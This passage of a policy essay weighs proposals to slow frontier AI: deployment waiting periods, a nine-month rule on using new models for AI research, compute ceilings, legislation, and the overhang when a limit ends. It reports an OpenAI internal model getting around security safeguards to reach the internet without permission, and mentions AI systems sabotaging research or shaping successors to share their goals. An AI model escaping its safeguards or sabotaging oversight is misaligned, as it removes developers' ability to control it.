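Gould and Bostock give the same explanation for the small numbers: during each wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Häggström made a simpler estimate for the 14-day wait. He assumed six more generations of models before humans lose control and no progress during the waits, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days.

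Gould and Bostock estimate that Amodei's waiting periods would not provide the extra year or two he wrote about in September. The two sets of estimates agree partly because they come from the same model, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty around the medians is wide. He also generously assumed that the 60- to 90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

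The 2-to-3-day figure also leaves out some possible benefits of a six-week delay. If Anthropic fixes a serious security weakness before there is a stronger model to steal, the delay is useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it.

### Using only old models for research

The AI Futures Project's August proposals included a much longer wait. Companies could use an AI system to do or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, though they could still train and sell newer models. If the time horizons of the best models doubled every four months, a nine-month-old model would have a horizon about a fifth as long as the newest one's (2^(−9/4) ≈ 0.21).

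Customers would therefore get each model before the developer's own researchers could use it for AI research. The project sees this as an advantage, because the public and the government would learn what a model can do before it helps build stronger ones. The rule would also delay when an AI system could sabotage the research or shape its successor to share its goals.

The limit would slow research more as progress accelerated. In the invented example where each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did, suppose a new model comes out every three months. A nine-month rule then keeps researchers three models behind, and they work at about 30% of the speed they could otherwise reach. If a new model came out every month, they would be nine models behind and work at less than 3% of that speed. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development could accept the rule because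 they would expect it to change little.

The project expects the rule, compared with minimum shares of compute for outside customers, to allow faster progress at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones, where it most wants the extra time. In Gould and Bostock's results, lengthening the wait from 14 to 60 days multiplied the delay by 3.4. If the same relationship held up to a nine-month wait, superintelligence would arrive about 15 months later. This is a rough extrapolation far beyond the waits they tested, so the real figure could be very different.

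*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) describes another variant, from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which the 60-day clock starts only when the company releases the model to the public. Patel argues that using a model to improve its successors is more dangerous than selling it, so a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to sell a model should not use it to build the next one. Under this rule, Anthropic's pause on releases would automatically keep its unreleased models out of capabilities research. But it could also push a company to release a model before its misuse filters were ready.

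### Deciding what counts as AI research

To enforce the nine-month rule, auditors would have to examine a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this with some practice. Some cases would be easy to judge, such as a model designing a new training method or running experiments to compare two methods.

Ordinary engineering is harder to classify. If an engineer used a new model to speed up the software that serves customers, the company could also run its training experiments more cheaply, since reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. A model that repairs a data-processing program may be helping the billing department, a safety test and the next training run at once. The project's rule covers anything that assists AI research, so it would forbid much of this work. Anthropic's 14-day promise covers only research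 *aimed* at improving capabilities, which allows more useful work but requires someone to judge its purpose.

Exceptions for safety research, testing and monitoring would be desirable, but each one is a possible loophole. The project suggests dropping them if they make the rule too complicated. Another option is to allow safety research only within a fixed share of compute and require the company to publish the results.

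annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, avoids most of these judgements by forbidding all internal use except safety testing during the wait. A company would send an auditor a hash of the model's weights, like the hashes that inspectors would collect in data centers. The clock would start on the day the hash arrived, with a wait of perhaps 10 days at first and up to 90 later. The rule would cover any version substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a series of small improvements would eventually trigger it. In an emergency, the auditor could approve early use of one named version, for instance to stop a harmful model that was already causing damage.

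This version is easier to check, but the company's accountants and lawyers would have to wait along with its researchers. It also covers only what happens inside AI companies. Once a new model is on sale to the public, a university or a start-up could use it for AI research. To apply a nine-month rule to them, the seller would have to monitor customers' work and decide which of it counted as AI research.

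### Rivals and the distance to China

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet without permission. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could rise as people grew more capable and more confident in safety methods, but they are still closer to a capability ceiling than anything Amodei proposes. Reece sees Amodei as concerned with how fast AI advances, and OpenAI with how much smarter than people it should become.

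Parekh reports that the heads of several rival companies supported the September essay within hours, although Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. A company gives up little by supporting a common limit that does not yet exist. Amodei will adopt only 14 days on his own, and wants the 60 to 90 days to apply to everyone.

China's distance behind affects how long an American ceiling could last. Analysts usually measure it by choosing a level of ability x and comparing dates:

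lag(x) = (date a Chinese model reached x) − (date an American model reached x)

On AISI's cyber ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro from October 2026 matched a Claude model from June, a lag of about four months. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, while the AI Futures Project estimated 4 to 8 months. The size of the gap depends on the test and on whether it is measured from the end of training or from release. While Anthropic holds back its new models, comparing public models will make China look closer than it is.

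Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race this close. If the estimate of 2 to 3 days is right, however, the delay has set back Anthropic's research much less than its launch date. It would then do little harm to the company's competitive position but also do little to slow dangerous capabilities. A rule strong enough to delay superintelligence by 15 months could use up the whole American lead, although Chinese developers would also slow down if they had fewer American advances to copy.

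Amodei would protect the lead with tighter chip export controls, and Mowshowitz lists three bills he supports for this purpose. He also welcomes a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other.

### Voluntary promises and unfinished laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counts four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits. Amodei says the accord encourages the whole industry to adopt measures similar to his embedded evaluators.

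According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the Accord is morally binding and leaves open the possibility of legislation. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules, though Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Its main commitments cover how companies check their models and don't limit how capable the models may become, so a company could meet all of these commitments while improving its models at full speed.

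Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. As *Reason* reported in November 2026, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it, and unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Like the nine-month rule, such a ban would raise the question of which uses of AI count as improving AI.

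Some kind of law has become more likely since the midterm elections in November. CyberScoop reports that a backlash against AI and data centers partly defined the campaign, and that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had said AI regulation would be a top priority for a new Democratic majority. But a bill must also pass the Senate and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Parekh writes that Washington had called the September essay a hoax.

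A law can also end after it takes effect. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists several ways this could happen. The law may expire, a court may strike it down, or a new government may repeal it. A rival country's sudden advance could also frighten legislators into lifting it, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik frightened Americans in 1957. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. That would offer some protection, because a state's rules would stay in force if Congress repealed its own.

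Outside evaluators could help any of these arrangements last by showing each company that the others are complying. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's, which could in principle let them settle the commenters' question about whether its training pause was real. But if they had to redact as much as METR did in October, a competitor deciding whether to slow down would have to trust much of their account without seeing the evidence.

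### What happens when a limit ends

During a pause, companies may accumulate chips and ideas that they can use as soon as it ends. People call this an overhang. AI Impacts, a research group, contrasts two simple possibilities for a developer who has stopped increasing the size of its training runs. It might jump straight to where it would have been without the pause, or it might resume at the old rate from where it stopped. If the developer recovers a share f of the missed progress, a pause of length T has a lasting effect of

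lasting delay = (1 − f) × T

The estimate of 2 to 3 days for Anthropic's six-week delay corresponds to an f of about 93% to 95%. A value this high makes sense when research continues during the delay. If research stopped too, f would be lower because fewer new ideas would be ready to use when training resumed.

AI Impacts, writing when GPT-4 was the leading model, thought the truth lay between the two extremes and gave reasons to doubt a full catch-up. Developers learn from each large training run, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a company that had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers and speed up research. A company under a ceiling would miss some of these benefits.

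Compute that builds up under a limit could still cause a large jump in capability when the limit ends. Suppose a government froze the size of training runs for two years, while the compute available for a run grew fivefold a year and companies' methods became three times as efficient each year. When the limit ended, a company could do a run with 25 times as much compute and methods nine times as efficient, or 225 times the effective compute. If deployment kept growing, the company would probably already have the chips, having bought them to serve customers. A ceiling that lets deployment grow therefore leaves more compute available for catching up than a halt to all AI would.

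How harmful such a jump would be depends on how people use the pause before it. They can secure data centers, write laws and adapt to existing models. But if models then pass quickly through the most dangerous levels, safety researchers will have little time to study them at the stage when AI Impacts thinks research time is most valuable.

It therefore favors a ceiling that rises gradually, or one that is replaced by regular safety audits, over one that simply expires. In the example, the government could let the permitted compute double every three months, which is 16-fold a year. Companies' potential compute would still grow fivefold a year, so the 25-fold gap would close in a little under three years. However, the better methods would all be available for the first new run, so the limit would have to start about nine times lower to prevent an immediate jump. A gradual rise also works only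 if the government keeps to the schedule, because a court ruling or a panicked repeal would lift the remaining limit all at once.

Another way to avoid a sudden end is to tax research compute, at a rate that rises with the amount a company uses, and ban only the largest amounts. Companies would continue training, so they would learn from each step and have less to catch up on. If the tax led a company to halve its research compute, Greenblatt's formula suggests that its methods would improve at about 73% of their former speed (0.5^0.45). Legislators could raise or lower the rate as evidence came in.

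But a tax does not cap capability, and a company that expected enormous profits from being first might pay it. A tax would also leave the stock of chips in place. If it led a company to move half of its research chips to serving customers, the company could move them back within days of repeal.
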